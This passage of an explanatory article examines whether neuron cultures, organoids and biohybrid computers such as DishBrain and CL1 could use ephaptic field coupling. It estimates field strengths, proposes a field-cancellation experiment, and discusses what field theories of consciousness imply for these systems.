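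But the roomy channel is also a problem for the ephaptic explanation. If the axons fill 2 per cent of the cross-section, and the culture fluid is about 0.7 times as resistive as the inside of an axon, Goldwyn and Rinzel's coupling number *κ* is about 0.014. For identical axons that fire together, cable theory predicts a spike speed proportional to 1/√(1 + *κ*), so four axons should slow each other by less than 1 per cent.

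A difference that small would be hard to detect among 60 to 100 spikes from axons that naturally vary in speed. Either the current had much less room than the channel's dimensions suggest, perhaps because supporting cells partly filled it, or something other than the field caused most of the slowing. Experimenters could test this by varying the channel height, since halving it should roughly double *κ*. Striebel and colleagues measured only the potential outside the cells and inferred the coupling from its expected effects. Recordings from inside the axons would show whether their membrane voltages shifted as the theory predicts.

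The researchers say that ephaptic coupling very likely matters in intact brains, but that this "remains to be proven". Their circuits resemble the tightly packed nerve fibres in which ephaptic effects were first found. The circuits provide little evidence about the cortex, where thousands of cells generate the field.

### Do organoids have fields like a brain's?

Organoids produce rhythms. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* describes a 2019 study in which Cleber Trujillo and colleagues recorded from cortical organoids every week for ten months. Activity became stronger and more synchronised with age. *Progress of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Technologies to Understand Genetic Epilepsy* reports that the organoids also developed nested oscillations, in which the phase of a slow rhythm controls a faster one, as happens in the brain. Drug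 experiments showed that the rhythms depended on both excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

Later work suggests that inhibitory neurons are the important component. *GABAergic interneuron diversity and organization* reports that they made up about 15 per cent of the neurons in cortical organoids after ten months. When another group fused cortical organoids with organoids that supply inhibitory neurons, the fused tissue produced complex rhythms that were absent from purely cortical tissue. *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids* (Sharf, van der Molen and colleagues, 2022) also describes oscillations.

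Organoids can produce a rhythm in the extracellular potential without a strong field throughout the tissue. Their activity is synchronized, as a strong field requires, but their cells are not aligned in ordered layers. The neurons form patches that face in many directions, so much of the current from one patch cancels the current from another.

A rough calculation shows how much the alignment of neurons affects the field in an organoid. Suppose an organoid half a millimetre wide contains 10,000 neurons, all active at once, each driving one nanoampere over a tenth of a millimetre. If they all pointed the same way, the field inside would be about 5 volts per metre, as strong as in many parts of a living brain. If they pointed at random, the organoid as a whole would contribute about a hundredth of that, or 0.05 volts per metre. A neuron would still be exposed to stronger fields from its immediate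 neighbours, but these would vary from cell to cell instead of pushing a whole group in the same direction.

Organoids are also limited in size. *Neuromechanobiology* notes that they lack working blood vessels, and oxygen from the surrounding fluid can reach only a limited depth in the tissue. Joining several organoids would make a larger piece of tissue, but it would not align the cells.

Flat cultures are even less like cortex. Their dendrites spread sideways in all directions over the array, and current escapes into the deep layer of salty fluid above them, which conducts about five times as well as grey matter. One nanoampere entering the fluid at the surface of the array changes the potential 50 micrometres away by about 2 microvolts, compared with 5 microvolts in grey matter. Even if the million cells in a DishBrain culture fire in synchrony, they don't build up a field like that of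 a cortical column.

### The electrodes add a field of their own

Biohybrid computers also expose their neurons to fields that no brain produces. The best settings on the CL1 used pulses of 2.5 microamperes that lasted 40 or 80 microseconds. In culture fluid above an insulating plate, one such pulse produces a field of about 27 volts per metre 100 micrometres away and about 1 volt per metre half a millimetre away. Zhou and colleagues sent pulses through all the input electrodes at once, so the fields added together.

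These pulses are meant to make neurons near the electrodes fire, and they are much too short to act like a slow brain rhythm. But if a culture did respond to a field during a task, the field might well have come from the electrodes. Similarly, an outside voltage set the rhythm for the polymer devices in a shared electrolyte.

The electrodes also detect the neurons' spikes through the potential in the fluid, but this does not show that the neurons affect each other through that potential.

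### A test for ephaptic computing

None of these systems has been shown to use ephaptic coupling for its task. In the control experiments for DishBrain and the CL1, arrays without neurons did not improve over time, which indicates that the cells did the learning. Zhou and colleagues also reassigned the recorded activity to the wrong moves, and the improvement disappeared, so it depended on where in the culture the spikes occurred. Both results would be the same whether the neurons communicated only through synapses or also through fields.

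Blocking the synapses would not settle the matter, because the culture would probably stop performing the task. In the ferret slices, the most persuasive control was turning half of the slice upside down, which abolished the effect. An experimenter could not use that control here, because the neurons in a flat culture, and in most of an organoid, have no common orientation to reverse.

A better test would cancel the culture's own field while it performed a task it had already learned. A dense array would measure the slow part of the extracellular potential, below about 100 hertz, and inject weak currents to oppose it. Spikes are much faster, so the computer could still detect them. The experimenter would compare three conditions in the same culture:

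| Condition | Injected current | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | How well the culture usually performs |
| Cancellation | Opposes the culture's field from moment to moment | Whether removing the field affects performance |
| Replay | The same currents, recorded in an earlier session | Whether any current of that strength is disruptive |

If performance fell during cancellation but not during replay, the culture was probably using its field. Recordings from inside a few neurons would have to confirm that the currents cancelled the field at the membrane rather than imposing a new one. The experiment would be much easier than in a monkey's brain because the cells lie directly on the electrodes, but a flat culture may produce too little field to cancel.

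Engineers could instead design a biohybrid circuit to depend on the coupling. Two groups of axons could run through either one shared channel or two separate channels of the same length, with the same synapses at the far end. If the axons slowed each other, signals travelling together would arrive later through the shared channel, and the circuit could use the delay to detect whether its inputs had coincided. The delay would have to be larger than the one calculated for Striebel's channels. A spike moving at half a metre per second covers 0.8 millimetres in 1.6 milliseconds, so slowing it by 1 per cent would delay it by only 16 microseconds. Narrower or longer channels would increase the delay.

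### What the theories of consciousness imply

Hales's theory is the most favourable to these systems because it requires real membrane fields at natural size, which every living neuron has. Pockett's theory is much less favourable, because it requires a particular pattern of positive and negative layers that neither a flat culture nor a disordered organoid can easily make. McFadden's theory would require the neurons' combined field to carry complex information and influence their firing, which the cancellation test would examine.

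Disordered layers matter less on Godfrey-Smith's view, which does not depend on vertebrate anatomy. An organoid with nested rhythms that interact with its spikes already has something like the activity he describes. A culture that plays *Pong* also has a very crude link between sensing and acting, and he thinks such a link contributes to a point of view. His view therefore gives us more reason to ask whether a large organoid with rhythms and a simulated body might feel something than to ask whether a digital chip might. Thomas Hartung, who works on biocomputing at Johns Hopkins University, told *Biocomputing* that today's experiments are still very far from anything that should concern ethicists.

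The theories also differ over HIVE, whose 15 cultures exchange signals electronically but sit in separate baths, so they share no field of significant strength. A field theorist would therefore not expect connecting them to merge them into one mind, however well they cooperate. A functionalist would consider how closely the signals tie the cultures together, and Godfrey-Smith would consider whether they come to share a rhythm.
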